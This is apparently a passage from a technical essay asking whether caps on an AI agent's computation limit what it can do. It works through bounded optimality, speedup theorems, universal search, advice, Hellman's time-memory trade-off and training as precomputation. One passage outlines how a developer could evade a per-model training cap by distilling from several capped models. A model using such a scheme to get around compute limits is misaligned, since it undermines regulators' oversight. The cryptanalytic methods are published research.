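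Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counts the failure to find better attacks on lattices without the extra structure, even with a quantum computer, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. A strong model's failed attack is better evidence of security than a weak model's, but others can use that evidence only if they know about the attempt.

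CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken scheme. It also encourages *hybrids*, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. If an attacker has to break both schemes, the guarantee survives as long as either assumption holds. If each assumption had a 5% chance of failing within ten years and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real chance is probably higher, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in one scheme may well be good at finding them in the other.

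## Whether there is a best way to use a fixed number of steps

A cap limits how many steps an agent takes but not how well it uses them. The number field sieve factors large numbers in far fewer steps than trial division, and a program nobody has written yet may need fewer still. Premise 2 depends on the best program that fits under the cap, so it matters whether a best program exists and whether anyone could find it.

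### The best program of bounded length

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) asked what it means for an agent with limited computing power to act well. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. No real program can do this in any complicated environment, because working out the best action takes too long. A chess program that searches until it is certain may need $10^{50}$ times longer than the game allows.

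They therefore compare programs instead of actions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected score in the same environments. If V(p) is the expected score of program p over those environments, then p is bounded-optimal when

$$V(p) \geq V(q)$$

for every program q that the machine can run.

To model a compute cap, we can limit the candidates to programs that have at most L bits and always stop within T steps. The highest score among them is the *performance ceiling* for that machine and task. It always exists because there are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ such programs, and a finite list of scores has a highest one. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. Its $2^{26}$ bits can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has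 the best expected results under tournament rules.

The ceiling can't fall as T grows. Any program that stops within T steps also stops within a larger limit, so raising the cap only adds candidates. A particular agent can still do worse with more steps, for example if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The ceiling may also stay level for long stretches. Suppose an agent can choose among three procedures, which score 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 5 seconds and 0.7 after 7 seconds. The ceiling stays at 0.5 when the limit rises from 5 to 6 seconds, and it is 0.7 for any limit of 7 seconds or more.

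A compute cap limits how well an agent can perform, and the agent's program determines how close it gets to that limit. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that receives letters at unpredictable times and has to read the postcode on each one before the next arrives. A program that ran a well-chosen sequence of neural networks, from fast to slow, did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

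Even this small problem can be hard to optimise. John Binder showed that choosing the best sequence can take exponentially many queries if the designer can learn about the deadline only by asking how likely it is to have passed by a given time. For programs in general, running every candidate and comparing the scores would take far too many steps. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits, and running each for $10^{20}$ steps on a single input would take about $2.5 \times 10^{50}$ steps. Even if we had the best program, we would still need a proof that no other program scores higher, which is as hard to find as a proof of premise 2.

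An agent can use its limit well without knowing exactly what it is. It can run the best program for a limit of 1 step, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give the best answer so far when its time runs out. Russell and Subramanian prove that on a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program designed for the true limit. An agent that isn't told the size of its cap therefore needs a machine at most four times as fast to make up for it, provided it has good programs for the various limits.

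### Using steps well takes knowledge of the problem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set of candidates, each with a score that a search algorithm can learn only by testing it. They prove that any two algorithms do equally well after the same number of distinct tests, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

There are eight ways to assign scores of 0 or 1 to three candidates. Whichever candidate an algorithm tests first, that candidate scores 1 in four of the eight assignments. After testing two different candidates, every algorithm has found a 1 in six of the eight. Using the first result to decide what to test next doesn't help, because each untested candidate scores 1 in half of the assignments that fit the results so far. Averaged over all eight assignments, an algorithm that looks for higher scores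 near the best one so far does no better than one that looks for lower scores or picks at random.

The averages stop being equal once the agent knows something about the scores. Suppose 1,000 positions lie in a row, and their scores rise to a single peak and then fall. A program can test two neighbouring positions in the middle, see which scores higher, and discard the half that can't contain the peak. Ten rounds of this find the peak with about 20 tests, whereas testing positions at random takes about 500 on average. Shuffling the positions would remove the halving program's advantage.

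Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that if all the problems in a set are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance if and only if shuffling the candidates of any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. Rows with a single peak fail this condition, and they report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice probably fail it too. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes the related objection that the average includes an enormous number of unnatural problems that would never come up.

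So the theorem doesn't rule out a general-purpose agent, which only needs to be good at the kinds of problem that the world contains. Wolpert and Macready's more useful result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the probabilities of different problems. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) adds that nobody has a formal reason to expect an algorithm to perform well without first arguing for some such set of probabilities. Two agents with the same cap on tests can therefore get very different results because one knows more about the problem, and the cap doesn't limit what they know.

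The theorem also covers only black-box search. Wolpert and Macready leave out methods such as branch and bound, which use the structure of partial solutions to rule out many candidates at once.

### Fewer steps through bigger steps

A Turing machine can take fewer steps if each step does more. The *linear speedup theorem* applies to any Turing machine with at least two tapes that solves a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of size n. For any number c, however large, another machine with the same number of tapes solves the problem in at most

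$$\frac{f(n)}{c} + 2n + 3$$

steps.

The new machine packs m neighbouring cells of the old tape into one cell, using a larger alphabet. In m steps, the old machine's head can't get past the packed cells on either side of its current one, so the new machine reads those neighbours, looks up the combined effect of m old steps in its table of rules, and writes the result. This takes at most six moves, so m has to be a little more than 6c. The term 2n + 3 is the number of steps needed to pack the input.

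Suppose a computation takes $10^{20}$ steps on an input of a million symbols. With c = 1,000, the new machine needs about $10^{17}$ steps, but each of its cells holds the contents of about 6,000 old cells. If the old machine used three symbols (0, 1 and blank), the new alphabet has about $10^{2863}$ symbols, and no one could build the machine because its table needs rules for all of them.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) calls the theorem "cheating somewhat", but the theorem does show that a cap stated only as a number of Turing machine steps has little meaning. For any computation that takes $10^{23}$ steps on one machine, some other machine does the same work in about $10^{20}$, unless the input is enormous. So a cap has to specify the machine too, which is also why the performance ceiling is defined for a given machine.

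### A problem with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, even on a fixed machine. Write $t_P(x)$ for the number of steps that program P takes on input x. *Blum's speedup theorem* applies to every computable function r, however fast it grows. For each r, there is a yes-or-no problem such that for every program P that solves it, another program Q also solves it and

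$$r(t_Q(x)) \leq t_P(x)$$

for all but finitely many inputs x.

If $r(t) = 2^t$, then on any input where P takes $2^{1000}$ steps, Q takes at most 1,000, apart from the finitely many exceptions. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005) states that for any method that takes t(n) steps, there is another that takes log t(n). The theorem also applies to Q, so there is a method much faster than Q, and so on without end.

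In a blog post on optimal algorithms, Sheffield sketches the proof for $r(t) = t^2$. The right answer depends only on the length n of the input, and the following procedure defines it:

1. Put all programs in alphabetical order and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Call program i "too fast" on length n if it stops within $2^{2^{n-i}}$ steps.
3. Go through the lengths in order. At each length n, look among the first n programs for the lowest-numbered one that is too fast and not yet crossed off.
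4. If there is one, make the right answer for that length the opposite of its answer, and cross it off. Otherwise the right answer is "no".

If program i is too fast on infinitely many lengths, the procedure eventually crosses it off, since only i − 1 programs have lower numbers and each can be crossed off only once. Program i then gives a wrong answer. So if program i solves the problem, it must take more than $2^{2^{n-i}}$ steps on all but finitely many lengths.

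The obvious program for this problem carries out the procedure, and it spends most of its steps simulating the lowest-numbered programs. A faster one stores a short table about the first k programs, recording whether the procedure ever crosses each one off and, if so, at what length and with what answer. It then never has to simulate them, and takes about $2^{2^{n-k}}$ steps. To beat program i, store facts about the first i + 1 programs. The running time is then about

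$$2^{2^{n-i-1}} = \sqrt{2^{2^{n-i}}},$$

the square root of the least that program i can take.

At length 10, a program with facts about three others takes about $3 \times 10^{38}$ steps, and one more fact reduces this to about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Under a cap of $10^{20}$ steps, a program with facts about k others can handle lengths up to about k + 6.

### How much Blum's theorem matters under a cap

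Blum's theorem is compatible with a performance ceiling because the ceiling applies only to programs of at most L bits, and the theorem's faster programs need ever longer tables. For any fixed L and step limit T, there is still a best program.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a gain on any particular set of inputs, since the finitely many exceptions may include every input an agent will ever receive. Van Emde Boas (1975) points out in *Ten Years of Speedup* that a program is worthless in practice if it becomes faster only on inputs beyond $10^{1000}$. In Sheffield's example, the gain on input lengths that a capped agent can handle comes entirely from stored facts. An agent could do even better by storing the answers themselves, which takes one bit per length.

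The faster program is also hard to find. In 1971 Blum proved that if r grows fast enough, no general method can turn every program for such a problem into one that is faster by the factor r requires. In Sheffield's construction, the table is hard to fill in because nobody can tell in general whether an early program that hasn't been too fast on any length so far ever will be.

van Emde Boas describes a way to store less. Instead of the table, a program can store only the number of early programs that the procedure will ever cross off. It simulates the early programs until it has counted that many, and from then on it can ignore them. The number is between 0 and k, so one of only k + 1 candidates is the right program, though we may not know which. This version is short, but it is slow on a first stretch of inputs whose length nobody can predict. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that the trade-off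 is unavoidable when r grows fast enough, because no computable formula can limit both the length of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it is not faster.

An agent that can accept finitely many wrong answers is better off. Blum showed that if every program for a problem has a speedup of this looser kind, a program can construct those speedups automatically. Asperti's *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework* gives a computer-checked proof that such "pseudo" speedups exist.

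Blum's problems are artificial, and in 1975 van Emde Boas knew of no interesting theory with the same property. But a weaker kind of speedup occurs in problems that mathematicians already studied, including the logic WS1S. Any program that decides which WS1S sentences are true takes a prohibitive number of steps on infinitely many sentences that a simple check could settle at once. We can add the check to the program, but the improved program has another infinite family of such sentences. So even when a problem like WS1S has a high lower bound, an agent can still answer infinite families of its sentences very quickly, and which families those are depends on the agent's program.

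### Searching through all programs

For problems whose solutions are easy to check, Leonid Levin found a single program that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor. *Levin search*, also called universal search, runs every possible program in parallel, checks what each one produces, and stops at the first correct solution.

There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal time. Hutter describes a simple schedule in which program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step of those left over, program 3 on every second step of those left after that, and so on. The order of the first few steps is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. Levin's version gives each program of l bits a share of $2^{-l}$ of the time, which favours short programs. If a program of l bits produces a solution in t steps, including the time to check it, the whole search takes at most about

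$$2^l \times t$$

steps.

For a given program, the factor $2^l$ does not depend on the size of the input, so it does not affect how running time grows. If P = NP, Levin search finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist. We could write Levin search down today without knowing which algorithm it would end up using.

Under a cap, though, the factor matters a great deal. A program of 100 bits is shorter than 13 characters of text. If such a program solves a problem in $10^6$ steps, Levin search may need

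$$2^{100} \times 10^6 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{36}$$

steps to do the same. That is more than $10^{16}$ times a cap of $10^{20}$. Within the cap, the search is guaranteed to find a program that takes $10^6$ steps only if the program has at most 46 bits. The general condition is

$$l + \log_2 t \leq 66.$$

This condition sets a minimum for the performance ceiling. Whenever a solution has a program that is short and fast enough, at least one agent under the cap finds it. But we can infer little from the condition about how an agent finds longer programs, because an agent that understands a problem doesn't have to try programs in order of length. Anthropic's model found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm with 14 million output tokens, while searching all programs as long as that algorithm would be hopeless.

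### Searching through proofs

Hutter's algorithm avoids the large multiplying factor and also works when solutions are hard to check. It starts from any correct program for a problem, however slow, or from a precise description of the problem. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, its main idea is to search through proofs instead of programs. Three processes run side by side:

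1. One process gets 10% of the time and writes out every possible proof in some formal system. It keeps any proof that a program p always gives the same answers as the original and takes at most $t_p(x)$ steps on input x.
2. Another process, also with 10%, calculates these time limits for the actual input.
3. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest known limit. If that program doesn't finish in k steps, the process starts again with a limit of 2k steps, using a better program if one has turned up.

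For every program p with such a proof, the total running time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

The middle term accounts for the time spent calculating the time limit, and it is usually small for long computations. The constants $c_p$ and $d_p$ depend on p but not on the input. The factor of 5 comes from the doubling, which can waste up to three quarters of the steps, and from the 20% of the time that goes to the other two processes.

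For large enough inputs, Hutter's algorithm, which is a short program, is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, as long as that program's time limit is quick to calculate. This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because Hutter's algorithm uses only programs that have a proof of correctness. Sheffield points out that the faster programs in Blum's construction exist, but we can't prove that their tables are right.

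The constant $c_p$ is the time it takes to reach the proof, and for a proof of ℓ bits it is about

$$40 \cdot 2^{\ell+1} \cdot \ell^2$$

steps, ignoring a further constant factor. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, gives about $10^{309}$ steps. With a cap of $10^{20}$, the search could reach proofs of at most about 48 bits, which is six characters. A useful proof that a program is correct is far longer than that.

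Hutter acknowledges that the constants seem to rule out using the algorithm directly, and suggests that better theorem provers could reduce them. He also asks whether searching for programs that are fastest on very large inputs will typically lead to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. His examples suggest that it will, though he thinks this might only reflect "our inability to do better".

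### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying matrices is one of Hutter's examples, and it takes up much of the computation in modern AI. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices uses $n^3$ multiplications. We can instead split each matrix, A and B, into four quarters and treat the quarters like numbers. The top right quarter of the product is then $A_{11}B_{12} + A_{12}B_{22}$, where the subscripts give the row and column of each quarter. Each of the four quarters of the product takes two multiplications of this kind, for a total of eight.

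In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his products are

$$P = A_{11}(B_{12} - B_{22}), \qquad Q = (A_{11} + A_{12})B_{22}.$$

Adding P and Q gives $A_{11}B_{12} + A_{12}B_{22}$, because the terms with $A_{11}B_{22}$ cancel. This still takes two products for one quarter, but P is also part of the sum for the bottom right quarter, and Q is part of the sum for the top left. Altogether, seven products are enough for all four quarters.

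The same method works on the quarters of each quarter, and every further level saves another eighth of the multiplications. Over ten levels, the saving is

$$\left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^{10} \approx 3.8.$$

For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten levels of splitting reduce the blocks to single numbers and cut the multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. However, Strassen's method needs 18 additions or subtractions of quarters at each level, instead of the schoolbook method's 4. If every operation counts as one step, ten levels reduce the total for these matrices by only 8%. Stopping after seven levels, at 8 × 8 blocks, and using the schoolbook method from there almost halves the total. Ten levels reduce the total by the full factor of 3.8 only when the smallest blocks are themselves large.

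If a method is repeated at every level, its number of multiplications grows as a fixed power of n. Strassen's exponent is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81. Over the following decades, mathematicians reduced the exponent to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). In early October 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presented an explicit version that month. The paper with the lower bound of $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions followed on 24 November and shows that 9/4 is the best possible exponent for every number system. A long-standing conjecture held that the exponent was 2, meaning that multiplying matrices could be almost as fast as writing down their entries (Maier,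 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

We therefore know roughly how far arithmetic methods can improve under a fixed cap. With $10^{20}$ multiplications, the schoolbook method can handle matrices with about 4.6 million rows and Strassen's method about 13 million, while the lower bound limits any arithmetic method to about a billion. At n = 1,000, an arithmetic method can use at most about 360 times fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method. We can't tell from the exponent alone how large the matrices must be before the October method beats Strassen's. Few other useful problems have upper and lower bounds this close together, and even these bounds don't apply to programs that work on the bits of the numbers.

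Matrix multiplication also has a natural counterpart to Blum's theorem. A reader's comment on Computational Complexity describes a result of Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd that no finite set of identities like Strassen's attains the best exponent. Whichever identity a program repeats, another one is faster on large enough matrices. For example, if the best exponent were 2.25, any such identity for matrices of 16 × 16 blocks would need at least 513 multiplications, because $16^{2.25} = 512$. The schoolbook method uses 4,096, and four levels of Strassen's use 2,401.

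Unlike in Blum's problems, these improvements have a known limit. At n = 1,000, a method with an exponent of 2.251 takes only 1.007 times as many steps as one with an exponent of 2.250, ignoring constant factors. A program can also switch to better identities as the matrices grow, bringing its exponent ever closer to 9/4.

Sheffield shows that, if we allow random choices, a single program multiplies matrices as fast as any other up to a constant factor. The program uses a check due to Rūsiņš Freivalds. To test whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B, it picks a random list v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. This takes only about $n^2$ operations, because it never multiplies two whole matrices. A wrong C fails at least half the time, so it has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 independent checks. Levin search can use this check to recognise a correct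 product without a proof that the program that produced it is correct. The constant factor is again $2^l$, so if the fastest method took 1,000 bits to write down, the search could be about $10^{301}$ times slower.

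## Precomputation: what a limit on running time leaves out

A program can save steps by using results worked out earlier. A runtime cap doesn't count the work behind those results, so the cap alone rules out much less than it seems to.

Stockmeyer and Meyer describe the extreme case. A machine can answer any finite yes-or-no problem in the time it takes to read the input, if all the answers are built into it. Its states form a branching tree. The machine starts at the root and goes left when it reads a 0 and right when it reads a 1. After n digits it reaches one of $2^n$ end points, each of which corresponds to exactly one input and stores the right answer. This takes n steps, however hard the problem is. Even for WS1S, the logic too hard for any circuit small enough to fit in the universe, such a machine would decide every sentence of 610 symbols in 610 steps, but it would need more than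 $10^{1097}$ end points.

So if a cap leaves an agent enough steps to read its input and doesn't limit the machine's size, premise 2 is false for every yes-or-no task with inputs of limited length. This doesn't contradict the time hierarchy theorem. In the proof of that theorem, each program fails when its input is its own text, but a program that lists the answers for all inputs of n digits is more than $2^n$ digits long, so its table doesn't include its own text.

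A table for 30-bit inputs has about a billion yes-or-no entries and fits easily on a phone. For 100-bit inputs, or about 13 characters of text, it has $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ entries. How much of a table a program can use also depends on how the program reads it. A program that has to start from the beginning can reach only the first T entries in T steps. Morizumi (2023) points out in *Computation with Large Advice* that a program that can jump to any entry can use a table of exponential size.

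Morizumi's example is merge sort, which keeps splitting a list in half, sorts the pieces and merges them again. The modified version stops splitting early and looks up the sorted form of each piece in a precomputed table. For 1,024 numbers between 0 and 100, this makes sorting roughly three times faster, ignoring constant factors, but the table needs about $10^{205}$ entries. Storing every answer usually takes far too much memory for the time it saves, and precomputation is useful in practice only because there are better things to store.

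### Advice

Theorists call stored information of this kind *advice*. An advice string may depend only on the input's length, so every input of that length gets the same string. The work of producing the string does not count toward the program's running time. *P/poly* is the class of problems that some program can solve in a polynomial number of steps with advice of polynomial length. Circuits of polynomial size can solve exactly the same problems, because the advice for length n can be a description of the circuit for that length.

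Advice can be far shorter than a list of answers. One well-known test for primes uses a chosen number a to check an arithmetic condition that every prime meets. An odd number that isn't prime fails the check for at least three quarters of the possible values of a, so the test is usually run with several random values. For numbers of up to 32 bits, though, the values 2, 7 and 61 are enough to detect every non-prime. Storing these values takes 11 bits, compared with 4.3 billion bits for a table of answers.

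One bit of advice per input length is even enough to solve some problems that no ordinary program can solve. If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, no program can tell us for every n whether program n ever halts when it starts with no input. We can write this question as a string of n ones, so each length has only one question. The advice for length n is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program with this advice checks that its input consists only of ones and outputs the bit, which takes about n steps.

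The right bit exists for every n, since program n either halts or doesn't, but no general method can find it. Advice in this sense is therefore much more powerful than anything developers could put into an agent.

### Advice from a machine with limits

The computer that produced an agent's weights had limits too. *On Bounded Advice Classes* (Marshall, Gyurik and Dunjko, 2024) includes such limits in its definition of advice. One reason is machine learning, where a training run uses a lot of compute to produce a comparatively small set of weights, and the model then takes little compute to run. Under this definition, one program writes the advice in a polynomial number of steps. It receives the input length but not the input, and it may call a solver for some harder class of problems. A second, weaker program then receives the advice and the actual input.

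If the solver is a real program, bounded advice can't make an undecidable problem decidable, because we could run the solver and then the program it advises as a single program. But Marshall and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that advice from an exponential-time solver lets polynomial-time programs solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

The proof starts with the time hierarchy theorem, which supplies a problem that programs can solve in about $2^{k^3}$ steps on inputs of k digits but not in $2^{k^2}$. Replace each input with a string of N ones, where N is the number that the digits stood for. Since k is about log N, the problem now takes more than about

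$$2^{(\log N)^2}$$

steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in N. For N = 1,000,000 it is more than $10^{119}$, while $N^3$ is only $10^{18}$. But there is only one question of each length, so the solver can work out the answer in advance and pass it on as a single bit.

Nobody knows whether weaker advisers help. According to Marshall and colleagues, advice from a solver for NP problems is useful to a polynomial-time program if and only if exponential-time programs would gain from such a solver. A proof that they would gain would also prove P ≠ NP. Like other results about growth rates, these theorems give no figure for what a training run of, say, $10^{26}$ operations adds to an agent.

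### One long search that makes later ones short

Cryptography does have figures. Suppose an attacker wants to find a secret key among N possibilities. Trying every key takes N steps and almost no memory. If the attacker has a table that lists the encrypted form of some standard message under every key, finding the key takes a single look-up, but the table has N entries. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found useful settings in between. Let f(K) be the result of encrypting the standard message with key K and trimming the output to the length of a key. The method is as follows:

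1. In advance, pick m random keys and apply f to each of them t times in a row, which gives m chains of keys. Store only the first and last key of each chain.
2. Later, when somebody encrypts the standard message with an unknown key K, trim the output to get f(K).
3. Keep applying f, up to t times, until the result matches the end of a stored chain.
4. Go to the start of that chain and apply f until f(K) comes up. The key just before it is normally K.

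A table of m entries therefore covers about mt keys. The chains start to run into each other and merge once $mt^2$ exceeds N, so Hellman stops there and builds t tables, each with a different way of trimming the output. The total memory is M = mt and the search time is T = t², so

$$TM^2 = (mt^2)^2 = N^2.$$

For $N = 2^{60}$, we can set both m and t to $2^{20}$. The advance work takes $2^{60}$ steps, about as many as trying every key once. The tables have $2^{40}$ entries and take up about 16 terabytes. Each later search needs about $2^{40}$ steps, a million times fewer than trying every key. Because the chains overlap a little, these tables cover just over half of the keys, and the attacker would need several times as many tables to cover nearly all of them. In a small trial with 10-bit keys, 20 of Hellman's tables covered 81% of the 1,024 keys.

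Under a runtime cap of $2^{50}$ steps, an agent that guesses keys succeeds about one time in a thousand. An agent that has the precomputed tables usually succeeds and uses only a small part of its cap. The T/N bound for black-box search doesn't apply to the second agent, because it isn't just guessing.

Hellman also designed a machine to attack DES, the 56-bit cipher that was then a US standard. He estimated that the parts would cost about $4 million. After a year of precomputation, each key would cost about $10 to find, compared with $5,000 for trying every key. Users can defeat the tables by mixing a fresh random value into each message, because the attacker then can't know in advance what users will encrypt, but the attacker can still find the key by trying every one.

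Aaronson's *NSA in P/poly* describes a 2015 attack that divided the work in a similar way. *Diffie–Hellman key exchange* lets two people agree on a secret over a public line using a large prime that anyone may know. With the number field sieve, almost all the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime. For one 512-bit prime, David Adrian and his colleagues spent about seven days on a few thousand processor cores and produced 2.5 gigabytes of data. They could then break any exchange that used the same prime in about 90 seconds on 24 cores.

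"Imperfect Forward Secrecy: How Diffie-Hellman Fails in Practice" estimates that attacking a 1,024-bit prime would take 45 million core-years in advance, and then 30 days on one core to break each key exchange that uses the prime. At 2.1 billion cycles per second, that is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ cycles in advance and $5 \times 10^{15}$ per exchange. The advance work is 30,000 times a cap of $10^{20}$ cycles, but an agent that received the finished database could break about 18,000 exchanges within the same cap. Many servers relied on the same 1,024-bit prime, so one database could be used against all of them. RSA isn't open to this attack because each RSA key has its own modulus.

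### Security definitions that leave out the cost of finding an attack

The definition of concrete security usually counts the length of an attacker's program as part of its running time, T, so an attack that stores a table of every key has a large T. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) showed that this correction is too small, because T still excludes the computation needed to find the program.

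One of Bernstein and Lange's examples is P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The standard attack takes about $2^{128}$ steps to break a key. An attacker who already has a suitable database of about $2^{86}$ points can do it in about $2^{86}$ steps, so by the usual definition of security P-256 is far weaker than cryptographers had assumed. But building the database takes around $2^{170}$ steps, four trillion times as many as the standard attack. They conclude that users have nothing to worry about and that the definition is at fault.

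Some of the attacks in their paper almost certainly exist, although nobody could ever find them. In one, the attacker takes two outputs of the AES cipher, adds a fixed string of 192 bits, and reduces the whole to a single bit with a hash function, which scrambles its input. For a typical string, this bit gives almost no information about whether the outputs came from AES or were random. But at least one of the $2^{192}$ possible strings should give the attacker an advantage of about $2^{-61}$, which is tiny but far more than an attacker could get by guessing keys in the same short time. The best known way to find this string would try about $2^{189}$ candidates and compute $2^{128}$ hashes for each.

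No single correction factor would fix the definition, because precomputation speeds up attacks on some systems more than others. It divides the exponent in the attack's running time by 1.5 for elliptic curves but by only 1.16 for RSA.

A real attacker has to do the advance work, so counting only the attack's running time makes a cipher look weaker than it is. A trained agent's developers have already done this work during training, so anyone who looks only at the runtime cap will usually underestimate the agent.

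### Training as precomputation

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computation at run time a given amount of training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method that trains a neural network through self-play and combines it with a search of possible future moves. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, always with searches of 64 positions. He then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions for a selection of the 9 × 9 networks.

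For the same playing strength on the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation made up for about 15 times less running computation. If C is the computation used in training and R the computation used in play, this means roughly

$$R \propto C^{-1.18}.$$

Training 100 times as much could therefore offset a runtime cap that cut R by a factor of 225. No further offset is possible once the search is down to a single position, because the network still has to run once.

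The result surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less computation at run time than in training. He later reasoned that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might come up. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. The factor of 15 comes from one board size, and the rate may be quite different for other tasks.

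A network can learn to play chess with almost no search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, started with 10 million games people had played online. They had the chess program Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds assessing each legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion assessments and took 24 years of processor time. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the assessments. During a game, the network scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without looking any further ahead.

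The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Games soon reach positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't simply be looking up answers.

However, playing without search can still take many steps. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each symbol of input. With about 80 symbols to describe a position and a move, and 30 legal moves to score, the network uses roughly $10^{12}$ operations per turn. Stockfish would spend 1.5 seconds on the same 30 moves, and on one processor core it may well use fewer operations in that time. A cap on the number of positions examined would stop Stockfish and hardly affect the network, while a cap on operations might do the opposite. The network also uses more operations than its strength requires, since Monroe and Chalmers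 (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched the strength of such networks with 30 times less computation, mainly by changing how the network represents the board.

Language models can also do advance work after training. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split maths problems into a background text and a question. The model saw the text first and could write down inferences from it before the question arrived. With this preparation, it needed about a fifth as many tokens after seeing the question to reach the same accuracy. When several questions shared a text, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that a token written while the user waits costs ten times as much as one written in advance.

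A meter that starts only when the question arrives doesn't count the tokens used to write the notes. If it counts those tokens the same as any others, the saving may be much smaller or disappear. Lin and colleagues also found that the notes helped most when the question was easy to predict from the text. Hellman's tables have the same limitation, because they are useless unless the attacker knows in advance which message people will encrypt.

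### Computation that arrives with the data

A training cap leaves out the steps that people and other programs took to produce the training data. In the chess experiment, it would exclude Stockfish's 24 years of processor time and all the thinking of the people who played the games. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and it lets the second model benefit from computation that only the first performed.

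A short piece of data can hold the result of a very long computation. Factoring the 896-bit RSA number took about 30 GPU-years, and the result is a 135-digit number that anyone can copy. An agent that has seen it can factor the same number with one division, but the factor doesn't help with any other key. A published algorithm is more useful because it works on new inputs. A model that reads about Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm in a paper doesn't have to repeat the 14 million tokens of work it took to find the algorithm's core.

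Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, compare advice with culture. Writing lets a society keep its solutions, so later generations don't have to work them out again. They say the comparison is limited because theorists define advice as the best possible string of a given length, and what people hand down is rarely that good. They think models in which the advice is random or untrustworthy are closer to the human case. An agent trained on human writing similarly inherits an enormous amount of finished work, some of it wrong and much of it irrelevant to the task.

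A developer could also use data to get around a training cap deliberately. Suppose the cap is $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations per model. Ten models, each trained with $10^{26}$ operations, could generate the data for an eleventh, also trained with $10^{26}$. Every run would obey the cap, but producing the last model would take $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ operations of training in total, plus the operations used to generate the data.

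### Repairing the cap

One repair is to cap training and running time together. Suppose an agent trains for S steps and runs for T steps. A single program could do both in turn, so it would solve the same task in S + T steps with nothing precomputed. Any theorem that no program can solve the task in S + T steps therefore applies to the trained agent too. This restores the argument from premise 2, but the theorem must now cover programs that run for longer. If T is $10^{20}$ and S is $10^{26}$, it must cover all programs that run for about $10^{26}$ steps. If training doesn't start from scratch, the total must also include the work that produced its data.

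The effect of a cap on total computation also depends on whether it applies to each answer separately or to all answers together. With Hellman's tables for $2^{60}$ keys, finding the first key takes slightly more computation than trying every key. Finding a million keys takes only about twice as much, whereas separate searches would take a million times as much. Aguirre's cap applies to the computation behind each output, including training. If such a cap is just high enough to permit finding the first key, it permits finding all the others too.

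A second repair is to limit the size of the weights. A trillion weights of 8 bits each can hold a full table of yes-or-no answers only for inputs of up to 42 bits, or about five characters of text. If the answers for 100-bit inputs follow no pattern, the weights can store fewer than one in $10^{17}$ of them, and the agent has to guess the rest. This guarantee holds for any amount of training and any data. But it covers only answers without a pattern, and the tasks people care about have patterns that much shorter advice might capture, as the three numbers for testing primes do.

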